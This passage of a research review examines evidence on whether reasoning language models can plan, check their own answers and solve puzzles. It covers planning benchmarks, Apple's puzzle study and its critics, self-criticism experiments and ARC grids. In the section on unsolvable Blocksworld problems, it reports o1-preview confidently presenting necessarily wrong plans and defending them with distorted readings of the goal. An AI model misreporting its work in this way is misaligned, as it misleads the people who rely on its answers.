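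A cleaner test would use domains that nobody has published. For *Reasoning Core*, Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2025) wrote a program that generates a domain's rules at random, with actions called "action_0" and facts called "fluent_0". They tested GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting and describe the tasks as challenging, but they give its planning score only as a bar in a chart. This is too little information to compare with the competition results.

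*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) also tested plain models on invented domains, one about assigning internet traffic to servers and another about moving patients between hospital beds. It deliberately left out reasoning models. Across the four models tested, the new domains were not consistently harder than three classical ones. The best model, GPT-4o with a prompt to think step by step, solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks across all five domains. However, the actions kept their ordinary names, and most tasks were short. A plain model can evidently plan in an unfamiliar domain when the words make sense, so GPT-4.1's fall to zero under random names probably had more to do with losing meaningful words than with losing a remembered domain.

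### Weaker results on other tests

*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) found a much wider gap between models and planners. Fast Downward, in its LAMA configuration, solved 97.85% of the 93 problems, while the best models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, solved 63.4%. Essentially the same planner solved only 57% of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks, so Goebel and Zips's older problems were much easier for a planner. The reasoning models of early 2025 still solved far fewer of them than the planner did.

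Most of their failures came in a few domains. Both models solved every Blocksworld and elevator problem. In Barman, where a robot mixes drinks with a limited number of clean glasses and shakers, o1 solved 4 of 14 problems and Claude solved one. In Tidybot, where a household robot clears up objects on a grid, each model solved one of 19. Part of the difficulty may have come from the answer format, which required a written reason and a confirmation for every action, and Barman plans run to almost 100 actions.

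All of these problems came from competitions held between 2000 and 2014, and Goebel and Zips question whether the successes show reasoning or recall. They note that most plain models also did very well on the elevator problems. Recall is a reasonable explanation for that result but a weaker one for Blocksworld, where switching on extended thinking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 80% to 100%, even though both versions had presumably been trained on the same material.

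Most real planning problems are not written in PDDL. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from the similarly named PlanBench, contains 467 tasks written in ordinary language on topics such as staff rotas, student groups and power supply, each with a checklist of requirements. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting met 92.35% of the requirements but produced a fully correct plan for only 63.17% of the tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro met 88.36% of the requirements and fully solved 53.25% of the tasks.

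Zhao and colleagues interpret the gap between the two figures as a sign that models make good local decisions but struggle to combine them into a consistent plan. The gap could also come from an accumulation of independent errors. A model that meets each requirement 92.35% of the time would then complete a six-item checklist about 62% of the time. Among GPT-5.4's failures, 65.5% were wrong calculations or assignments, and only 11.3% came from losing track of a changing situation.

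The grading is somewhat uncertain because another language model judged whether each requirement was met, and one mistaken rejection is enough to fail a correct plan. The researchers also made tasks harder when a smaller model solved them. PlanningBench shows that the best models often make mistakes in realistic planning, but it does not show how they compare with other planners, because the researchers did not run conventional scheduling software on the tasks.

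In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on 300 PlanningBench tasks. Its share of complete solutions on TravelPlanner, a separate set of trip-planning problems, rose from 28.85% to 46.86%. Kambhampati had said in 2023 that more training on planning problems might raise scores by turning planning into retrieval. But this model trained on few tasks, all from a different benchmark, so it probably learned something more general than plans to retrieve, perhaps a habit of working through every constraint.

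### Two planning abilities

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, suggest that "planning" covers two abilities, only one of which is improving. They used 1,040 questions from a test on which most of the largest models score below 65%, as Kokel (2026) reports in *ACPBench Hard*. The questions cover parts of planning. Some ask which actions are possible now or what an action would change, and others ask what can be reached from a given situation or which facts are landmarks.

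Huang and colleagues analysed the answers as if they were exam results. In the simplest model of an exam, a candidate has one ability θ, a question has one difficulty b, and the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−b)), which is 50% when θ equals b. The model that best balanced fit and simplicity gave each candidate two abilities, calculated a chance of success for each, and multiplied the two chances. A candidate with a 90% chance on one ability and a 20% chance on the other would answer correctly 18% of the time, so strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other.

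*Operational reasoning*, which means tracking what each action requires and changes, improved with model size and with longer reasoning. *Structural enumeration*, which means surveying what can be reached and what every solution must pass through, stayed flat. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning step by step, correctly answered 93.1% of the questions about checking a plan, but only 6.9% of those about which actions can ever be reached.

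A follow-up experiment gave the same model a full list of what was reachable, and its score on questions about reachable states rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list itself, the score fell to 35.4%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model can read such a list but cannot produce one. That conclusion rests mostly on the questions about reachable states, since the full list raised the score on reachable actions only from 6.9% to 10.0% and did not help with landmarks.

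These findings are compatible with the competition results, because a model can solve a planning task by finding one route to the goal without mapping everything it could reach. The study also covered only open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. Its findings may still help explain why models trail LAMA in a domain like Sokoban, where a solver has to recognize in advance that a move will make the goal unreachable.

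### Cost and guarantees

LAMA ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory, while DeepSeek R1 needs an estimated 1,000 GiB or more on specialised chips. OpenAI and Google do not disclose the hardware behind their models, so outsiders cannot calculate the energy used per plan, but Corrêa and colleagues estimate that LAMA is orders of magnitude more efficient overall. They paid $100.47 to run GPT-5 and $9.13 to run R1. If those totals cover both sets of names, each attempt cost about 14 cents with GPT-5 and just over one cent with R1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored nearly the same on the tasks with random names, but it wrote many more intermediate tokens and so used more computation.

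Planners also provide guarantees that language models do not. LAMA is *sound*, meaning that every plan it returns is valid, and when it fails it returns nothing. A language model may return a long, plausible plan with an illegal action in the middle. A validator can catch the error with little computation if someone has written down the exact rules, but it cannot produce a valid plan to replace the faulty one. Language models also lack *completeness*, the guarantee of finding a plan whenever one exists.

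In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) therefore favour using a language model once, to write a solver for a whole family of problems. People can check the solver and then run it as often as they like with little compute. Chen and colleagues' Python programs are solvers of this kind. They are provably sound, and within fixed limits on time and memory they solved more competition problems than the classical planners did.

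### The verdict for reasoning models

As Bohnet and colleagues summarise the 2024 paper, the slogan "LLMs can't plan" meant that language models can support planning but cannot generate correct plans autonomously. Gemini 3.1 Pro generated correct plans for 245 competition tasks, and still solved 231 when the tasks used random names. It had no tools and no feedback from the validator, which checked its plans only after it had finished. If the claim covers reasoning models, these results refute it.

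Gemini 3.1 Pro also failed 115 tasks, which is a good reason to check its plans before relying on them. But Scorpion Maidu failed 126 with half an hour per task, so a failure rate of that size cannot show that a system is unable to plan. Kambhampati separately makes the stricter demand that a planner be able to guarantee its answers, and none of the reasoning models in these studies can do that.

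## Longer and impossible problems

The approximate retrieval view predicts that a model's accuracy will collapse on problems longer than those in its training text, as GPT-3's did on long multiplication. The first reasoning models did not refute this prediction, because the PlanBench problems that o1 solved had at most five blocks.

The *inference horizon* is Kambhampati's term for how far a model's training lets it follow steps reliably. Newer models seem to have a longer horizon, though the gains are uneven. In July 2026, Kambhampati still thought that "most of the time they probably are not learning the algorithm" (Quanta Magazine, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*).

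### o1 on larger and unsolvable problems

In September 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview on 110 larger Blocksworld problems with ordinary names. The problems had 6 to 20 blocks, and their shortest solutions took 20 to 40 steps. The model had solved 97.8% of the small problems, but it solved only 23.6% of the larger ones, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 steps.

A constant error rate per step would not produce such a large drop. Even if every small problem had needed only two steps, a model with the error rate implied by 97.8% would still complete a 40-step plan 64% of the time. Each step must have become harder as the number of blocks grew, or something else interfered. Valmeekam and colleagues noticed that o1-preview's use of intermediate tokens levelled off on longer problems and suspected a cap on those tokens, which may have lowered its scores. Later reasoning models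 wrote valid plans of more than 500 steps, so 28 steps was not a limit for reasoning models in general.

The group also made 100 of the small problems impossible by adding one condition to each goal, such as putting A directly on C when the goal already put A on B. o1-preview recognised 27% of these problems as unsolvable. It returned an empty plan for 19% and a complete, confident and necessarily wrong plan for the other 54%. With random strings as names, it recognised 16% and wrote full plans for 79%. It also called 11.5% of the solvable random-string problems impossible. Earlier models had hardly ever called any problem impossible.

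o1-preview sometimes defended its impossible plans. Valmeekam and colleagues describe one answer in which it counted a goal condition as met because the condition had been true at some point during the plan. In another, it counted A as on C because A was on B and B was on C. The researchers had written these problems in formal language to exclude such readings.

In Blocksworld, any consistent arrangement of blocks is reachable, so an impossible goal must contradict itself. A solver could have found the contradiction by reading the goal carefully. Showing that no plan exists is usually harder than finding one, because it means ruling out every route, but here it required no search. These failures therefore count against o1-preview more than its failures on long plans do.

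### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple released the best-known test of the prediction, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They used four puzzles whose size they could adjust. One was a version of Blocksworld. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces on a line swap sides by sliding and jumping forwards. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver must move a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

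The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and compared DeepSeek R1 with V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. On the smallest puzzles, the non-reasoning models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write fewer intermediate tokens, although they were well below the token limit.

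Shojaee and colleagues supplied an algorithm in the prompt for two of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and the models failed at about the same sizes as they had without it. The researchers had expected that carrying out a given method would take much less work than finding one.

The solution to the Tower of Hanoi gets longer quickly as discs are added. To move n discs, a solver moves the top n−1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the n−1 discs onto it. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The table is based on an assumed ten tokens per move. Its last two columns give the chance of finishing without an error for a solver that gets each move right 99.9% or 99.99% of the time.

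| Discs | Moves | Tokens in the answer | Success at 99.9% per move | Success at 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% | 66% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | under 0.1% | 44% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost 0 | 4% |

### Objections to the Apple study

The most widely read reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment that Anthropic's model Claude Opus mostly wrote. Lawsen pointed out that the answer for 13 discs does not fit into 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues then dropped all sizes above 12 from their revised paper. But the models had started to fail at seven or eight discs, where the answer takes only one or two thousand tokens.

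Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the output limit, and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But stopping early would not produce wrong moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves, typically around move 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten discs. The output limit therefore explains only the failures at the largest sizes.

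Lawsen's second objection was correct. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the Apple researchers had marked models wrong for not finding one. They removed those cases too. The main finding still held, because the models' failures on this puzzle had mostly begun at three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

Critics also objected that the models had no access to tools. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, and nearly all of the small number of attempts worked. This is weak evidence against retrieval, because programs for the Tower of Hanoi are standard teaching examples.

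In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) of Pfizer let OpenAI's o4-mini run Python code on a River Crossing puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four. When its first method failed in its own simulation, it switched to another that worked. The plain model GPT-4o had the same tool but carried out a faulty plan without detecting the error. Without tools, o4-mini failed even with five pairs and sometimes called solvable puzzles "logically impossible", much as o1-preview had. Shojaee and colleagues reply that tools change what is being tested, just as software would in an exam on integrating by hand.

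The result with the supplied algorithm is weaker than it first appears. Critics suggested that supplying the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi could not help because the models already knew it. Shojaee and colleagues responded with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle tries every legal move and backtracks from dead ends, so it does not specify the next move and still requires a long search. The Checker Jumping experiment shows that the models could not carry out such a search in text, but not that they fail to follow an algorithm that specifies each move.

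### Shorter answers and simpler puzzles

In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of one-way links between numbered points and asked for a path from one point to another, a task that avoids exponentially long answers. They measured difficulty by *lookahead*, the number of rounds of outward search a solver needs to identify the correct first step.

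On an older test of this kind, OpenAI's o3-mini had scored 99% and R1 96%, but the average lookahead in that test was below two. On the new problems, accuracy dropped abruptly, mostly at a lookahead of 100 to 200, and at smaller lookaheads when the starting point had more branches. The researchers could afford to run the larger o3 only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, where it solved 10% of the problems with two branches and none of the others. The reasoning models rarely reached their token limits.

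Models also failed on long chains, where each point leads to only one other, but every model was nearly perfect when the prompt listed the links in the order of the path. Rameshkumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the models lack reasoning ability rather than tokens. R1's intermediate tokens suggest a narrower fault. In 15 of 20 cases where it wrongly reported that there was no path, it had overlooked a link in the list and then continued correctly from that mistake. A person searching a long, unsorted list by eye would make the same kind of error. Success on the ordered lists doesn't prove that R1 had a sound method, though, since a model could copy them.

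The same group turned its networks into chains of invented facts, such as "if someone is imuack then they are detmi", and asked for the next step of a proof. Accuracy collapsed much earlier on this task, at a lookahead of roughly 16 to 32. With two branches, it then settled at about 50%, the level expected from random guessing.

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on an even simpler puzzle, a version of Sokoban with one box in a straight corridor. The solution is one direction repeated the right number of times. GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss 120B did worse once the solution needed more than about 25 moves. On long corridors, they often repeated themselves until they reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

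Monti and colleagues describe this as a limit on planning ahead, but their follow-up points to miscounting. They gave GPT-5-mini a conventional planner, so the model only had to describe the corridor in a formal language. Its scores improved only modestly. Its descriptions were almost always valid, but many gave the wrong corridor length, so the planner correctly solved a different puzzle from the one set. Results on long corridors are therefore weak evidence about whether these models can plan.

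### Would a careful reasoner collapse too?

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, propose testing whether a model truly reasons by how its accuracy falls as problems grow. They argue that reasoning should produce a gradual fall, and that an abrupt one would point to pattern matching. But their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi contradicts this, because it multiplies together the chances of getting each move right, which they note leads to a sharp collapse in accuracy.

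Each extra disc doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. In the Apple study, R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight discs, which corresponds to 99.3% accuracy per move. A solver that knew the method but made mistakes at that constant rate would solve 81% of puzzles with five discs, 66% with six, 43% with seven, 18% with eight and 3% with nine. In 25 attempts at nine discs, it would succeed about once or not at all, so occasional mistakes would produce the collapse reported for R1 at nine discs.

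Shojaee and colleagues argue against a similar explanation, that the errors come from choosing randomly among probable tokens. When they made R1 always choose the most probable token, it still collapsed, and did so one disc earlier. This rules out randomness as the main cause but does not rule out slips, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

They also point out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 discs, though it had got past move 100 with 10. If the model slips at a constant rate, its first error should come at about the same move in both puzzles on average, but the spread would be wide, so a few early failures prove little. If the errors came consistently earlier in the larger puzzle, slips alone would not explain the difference.

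River Crossing provides better evidence for the prediction, because neither the length of the answer nor a lack of tokens can explain the models' failures. With three pairs, six people and a boat can each be on one of two banks, so there are at most 2⁷ = 128 arrangements, many of which break the rules. A model with 64,000 tokens could use 500 on each. Yet the models mostly failed, and Claude made an illegal move as early as the fourth crossing.

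Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger versions of this puzzle are rare on the web, and a defender of the retrieval view would give the same explanation. Lawsen replies that the Tower of Hanoi is easier because a simple rule determines every move, while other puzzles require a search. Both explanations may be right. These models did well where they could apply a known rule and badly where they had to search systematically, which fits Kambhampati's original criticism of plain models.

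### GPT-5.5 and the verdict

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results were wrong. He blamed a peculiarity in how developers had trained older models, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards "do not suffer from this issue", but gave no figures. An April 2026 study by Utsho and colleagues is close to a rerun of Apple's tests. Its nine puzzles include three of Apple's four, and its models include Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro. Utsho and colleagues report that accuracy often fell by more than 50% once the puzzles passed a certain size. But their study does not test Bubeck's claim, because GPT-5 Pro is older than GPT-5.5.

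Other studies have had mixed results on Apple's finding that reasoning models write less on the hardest problems. Rameshkumar and colleagues also saw token use fall as lookahead increased, but Monti and colleagues saw the number of intermediate tokens rise steadily with the length of the corridor, even on problems that the models failed. Both studies and Apple's tested DeepSeek R1, so the drop in effort probably depends partly on the puzzle. Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's token use on Blocksworld grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan. In summaries of its intermediate tokens, the model lists the blocks above each one it needs and then clears them in order. This looks more like a serial procedure than recall, although such text may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

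As predicted, the reasoning models in these tests collapsed at some problem size. This is only weak evidence for the retrieval view, because a solver with the right method and a small chance of error at each step would also collapse. The limit of around 28 steps that o1-preview showed held for the models of its time but not for later ones. The stronger claim, that accuracy collapses once problems exceed the sizes seen in training, has not been tested on commercial models because their training problems are secret. Testing it would require training a reasoning model on problems of known sizes and predicting in advance the size at which its accuracy will collapse.

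## Checking their own answers

A solver that makes occasional mistakes can still finish a long problem if it notices and corrects them. In 2023, several research groups reported that language models could do this. They asked a model to criticise its own answer, put the criticism in the prompt and asked it to try again. Kambhampati rejected these reports, arguing that the model retrieves its criticism in the same way as its answer, so there is no reason to trust one more than the other. He wrote that self-checking makes results worse, because models accept wrong answers and reject right ones.

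### Why checking is usually easier than solving

The optimists relied partly on a standard idea from computer science, that checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. In graph colouring, a solver gives each point in a network a colour so that no two linked points match. With 17 points and three colours there are 3¹⁷ possible colourings, about 129 million, and nobody knows a method that quickly finds a valid one in every large network. But if the network has 24 links, checking a proposed colouring takes only 24 comparisons. Problems whose solutions are quick to check belong to a class called NP.

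Kambhampati accepts this but argues that it only helps a system that works the problem out. A retriever produces a verdict like those in its training text, without making the 24 comparisons, and it does so in the same way whether the problem is easy or hard to check.

This argument is incomplete because a model can write out the comparisons one at a time. At each step it then only has to look up two colours and compare them, which even a retriever might do reliably. Easier checking could therefore help when the model writes out the check.

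### GPT-4 as its own critic

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems. After GPT-4 wrote a plan, they used a separate prompt to ask it whether the plan was valid. If it found a fault, it received its own criticism and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 40 problems with a single attempt and 55 with self-criticism. It solved 88 when a conventional plan validator replaced it as the critic. The researchers suspected that the rise from 40 to 55 came partly from the extra attempts.

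GPT-4 did much worse at graph colouring when it criticised its own answers. In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested it on 100 small networks with 10 to 17 points. It coloured 16 correctly in one attempt but only one with self-criticism. At some stage it produced a correct colouring for 40 of the networks, but it recognised none of these colourings as correct. It usually claimed, wrongly, that two linked points had the same colour.

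The group's main study, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), added Mystery Blocksworld and the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Each task had 100 problems.

| Task | One attempt | Self-criticism | Sound verifier names the first error | Sound verifier picks from 15 fresh guesses |
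|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

For the last column, GPT-4 received the original question each time, with no feedback. Because this often worked about as well as feedback, the group concluded that most of the improvement came from having many guesses and a reliable way to pick the right one. They recommended LLM-Modulo, their design in which external verifiers check a model's guesses. They also reported very little difference between kinds of feedback, but in their own Blocksworld results, GPT-4 reached 60% when the feedback was only that a plan was wrong and 87% when it included the first error.

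In a separate test, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. It judged 72% of all the colourings correctly, but a checker that rejected every colouring would have scored 76%. GPT-4 also rejected 100 of 103 valid plans that used new names. With ordinary names, it rejected only 15% of the valid plans and passed 19% of the invalid ones. As the retrieval view predicts, changing the names removed nearly all of GPT-4's ability to recognise a valid plan, just as it had removed its ability to write one.

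GPT-4 approved 38 of 45 invalid plans in the 2023 planning study, a much higher error rate, but 19% is a fairer estimate. The study's figure covers only the final plan for each problem, and the process stopped as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan, so most of the invalid plans were counted because GPT-4 had just approved them. Kambhampati also cites this study as evidence that self-checking makes results worse, although GPT-4's score rose by 15 points.

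In the Game of 24, GPT-4 accepted 79% of correct expressions and 10% of incorrect ones. A checker with those rates still accepts many wrong answers when correct ones are rare. If 50 of 1,000 guesses are correct, it accepts about 40 of them along with 99 wrong ones, so only 29% of the accepted answers are correct. That would still be far better than the 5% of all guesses that are correct, yet GPT-4 scored 3% with self-criticism. Stechly and colleagues suspect that misleading criticism also steered later guesses away from the right answer.

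### Asking for a step-by-step check

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) later got a very different result with plain language models from October 2024. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, they told the model exactly how to check a plan. For each action, it had to look up the preconditions, check whether they held, and write out the situation after the action. The model could revise its plan up to ten times, and a validator graded only the final version.

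Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems rose from 49.8% to 89.3% when it checked each plan five times and took a majority vote. Its own criticism was almost as useful as the validator's, which raised accuracy to 91.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2% with a single check per plan. The smaller Gemma 2 did not improve on Blocksworld.

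Most of the improvement from self-criticism depended on the instructions. On 1,000 problems with up to seven blocks, Gemini solved about 56% at the first attempt and 79.5% after self-criticism with the full instructions. The final score fell to 74.4% when the researchers left the rules of Blocksworld out of the checking prompt, and to 64.0% when they also removed the three-step procedure. Without the request to check every action, it was 57.5%. The 2023 planning study had let GPT-4 decide how to criticize its answers, which may explain much of the study's poor result.

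The prompts also contained 16 solved planning problems. The 89.3% result used eight sample checks as well, whose verdicts the researchers had confirmed with a validator. Adding sample checks on the larger problems raised the score only from 79.5% to 79.7%.

When Gemini critiqued its own plans for renamed problems, it improved from 22.3% to 37.8%. Using the validator as critic instead gave 37.3%, so the model was limited by its ability to write plans rather than to check them. The researchers supplied the checking procedure, and a defender of the retrieval view could object to that, but Gemini still had to apply the procedure to plans it had just written, whose verdicts it could not have remembered.

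### Checking another model's answers

Self-checking looks weaker when a model only accepts or rejects finished answers. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested 21 post-trained models of up to 72 billion parameters as solvers and checkers on nine sets of problems. They measured *verifier gain*, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the solver's ordinary accuracy. In the Game of 24 example above, the gain would be 29 − 5 = 24 points.

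The gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked answers from a different family of models. Models were also more likely to accept a wrong answer from a model whose solutions resembled their own. Training for reasoning raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3 models by 35.4 points on average and made them better at checking other families' answers, but it also made them more likely to accept their own mistakes.

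Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from a second check because they have already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of those from DeepSeek's models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Such phrases do not prove that a check had any effect, and earlier studies found that many had little influence on the final answer. The experiment capped answers at 8,192 tokens and discarded any without a marked result, so it may have left out some of the hardest problems.

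One of their findings counts against Kambhampati's argument. Gains were larger on mathematics and logic puzzles such as Sudoku than on questions of fact. Solutions to mathematics problems and logic puzzles are much easier to check than to find, but that should not matter if models only retrieve their verdicts. The evidence is only suggestive, because the models may also have trained on more worked mathematics.

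Training can improve self-checking directly. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. One version learned to solve problems, and the other learned only to judge whether its own answers were right, using an answer key for the correct verdicts. Both versions then judged another model's solutions. The smallest model's accuracy stayed at 46% after training to solve but rose to 62% after training to check. For the largest model, with seven billion parameters, the two methods gave almost the same result, 68.8% and 69.5%, so the advantage may not extend to bigger models.

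Learning to check answers also helped the models solve problems. Across six mathematics tests, the largest model averaged 38.4% when trained only to check answers and 38.9% when trained to solve problems, and the version trained to check used about a quarter as many tokens. This result is hard to explain if answers and verdicts are separate pieces of remembered text.

### Systems that grade their own proofs

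Proofs are a harder test of self-checking, because a correct final answer does not show that the argument is valid. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, prompted the same model first to write a proof and then to act as a strict grader and list the proof's faults. The model revised the proof, and the system accepted it only if it passed five checks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The same models had scored only 21% to 38% when each picked the best of its own 32 attempts. We cannot attribute the whole improvement to self-criticism, because the system also let the models do much more reasoning.

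Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first trained a separate checker on proofs that human experts had scored. Their proof-writing model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when this checker easily found flaws, much as Kambhampati would have expected. They then made about a quarter of the model's reward depend on how accurately it assessed its own proofs. The final model writes, grades and revises proofs by itself, stopping when one passes all 64 of its checks. Human experts later graded its proofs for the same Olympiad and placed it at gold-medal level. When it did not fully solve a problem, it typically identified the real faults in its proof. Google DeepMind's Aletheia also generates, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) credits it with solving four open problems posed by Paul Erdős.

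Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, measured how often such checkers are wrong. They had three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each judge 300 difficult proofs eight times, and counted a proof as accepted only if every judgment was favourable. A panel of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 supplied the reference grades.

| Checker | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
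|---|---|---|
| General release | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement learning version | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Version trained on example proofs and checks | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| The two specially trained versions together | 1.1% | 81.3% |

The specially trained versions made different mistakes. The reinforcement learning version rejected six of the eight wrong proofs that the other accepted. But different models can still miss the same errors. At the 2026 Olympiad, both Nvidia's checkers and the outside panel gave credit for proofs of two problems that the official graders awarded one point out of seven. The reference grades in the table therefore probably contain errors too.

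*TCS-BENCH* (2026), a set of 300 problems in theoretical computer science, also supports using a second model to check proofs. It reports that when Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, its repeated checks were unanimous 93.4% of the time, so repeating the check rarely revealed doubt. Checks by a different model separated correct from incorrect proofs well, and would rank a random correct proof above a random incorrect one about 85% to 90% of the time.

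### The verdict on self-criticism

Proponents later said that reasoning models retrieve guesses, which an external verifier then filters. That description does not fit a system in which one model proposes an answer, finds its faults and decides when to stop. DeepSeek's checker and Chen and colleagues' models judged new work without outside help. A defender can reply that the verifier was present during training, since human experts scored the proofs used to train DeepSeek's checker and an answer key supplied the verdicts for Chen and colleagues' models. This defence is harder to apply to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which improved its plans with only instructions and examples in the prompt.

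The claim that language models cannot improve by criticising their own answers was wrong. GPT-4 got worse on three of the four tasks, but the claim was about language models in general and was based on how they work. Self-criticism raised the scores of Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which were also plain language models, by 21 to 40 points on Blocksworld problems from Kambhampati's own group. His warning about reliability was correct, since none of these models is a sound verifier. Even Nvidia's strictest pair of checkers accepted some wrong proofs, and it rejected four out of five correct ones.

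## Grid puzzles: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

While Kambhampati tested language models mainly on planning, Chollet used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles he had published in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The puzzles require almost no knowledge and each follows its own rule, so a system that can only retrieve stored answers or methods should fail. Researchers now call the original collection ARC-AGI-1. A harder one, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025.

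### One puzzle, worked through

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, typically three, and a new input grid. The solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to the new grid. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten possible colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. Language models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, one digit for each colour.

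*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a very easy puzzle in which each row of the input has one grey cell, and that cell's position determines the colour of the whole row in the output. The grids below follow this rule, with 0 for black, 5 for grey, 2 for red, 3 for green and 4 for yellow.

| | Input rows | Output rows |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 005, 050, 500 | 333, 444, 222 |
| Example 2 | 500, 050, 500 | 222, 444, 222 |
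| Test | 005, 500, 050 | ? |

Two rules fit Example 1. The colour might depend on where the grey cell is, or only on the row, with green at the top, yellow in the middle and red at the bottom. In Example 2 the top row turns red, so the second rule is wrong. The answer is therefore 333, 222, 444.

Solving this puzzle takes only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as counting, symmetry and the idea of an object, which children have by about the age of four. A language model has that knowledge too, but Chollet argued that it will not have seen this particular combination before and so has to work out a method on the spot. He blamed models' difficulty on the unfamiliarity of each new puzzle. He told Patel that the digit format was not the obstacle, because models trained on some of the puzzles could solve small variations of them.

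The puzzles stay novel only if they are kept secret. Chollet published 800 of the original puzzles and kept 100 private. ARC Prize, a foundation he co-founded, has run the ARC contests since 2024. Contest entries run offline on the private set. ARC Prize tests commercial models over the internet on a further "semi-private" set of 100 puzzles, introduced in 2024, so the models' developers could in principle keep a copy.

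### The forecast and the o3 result

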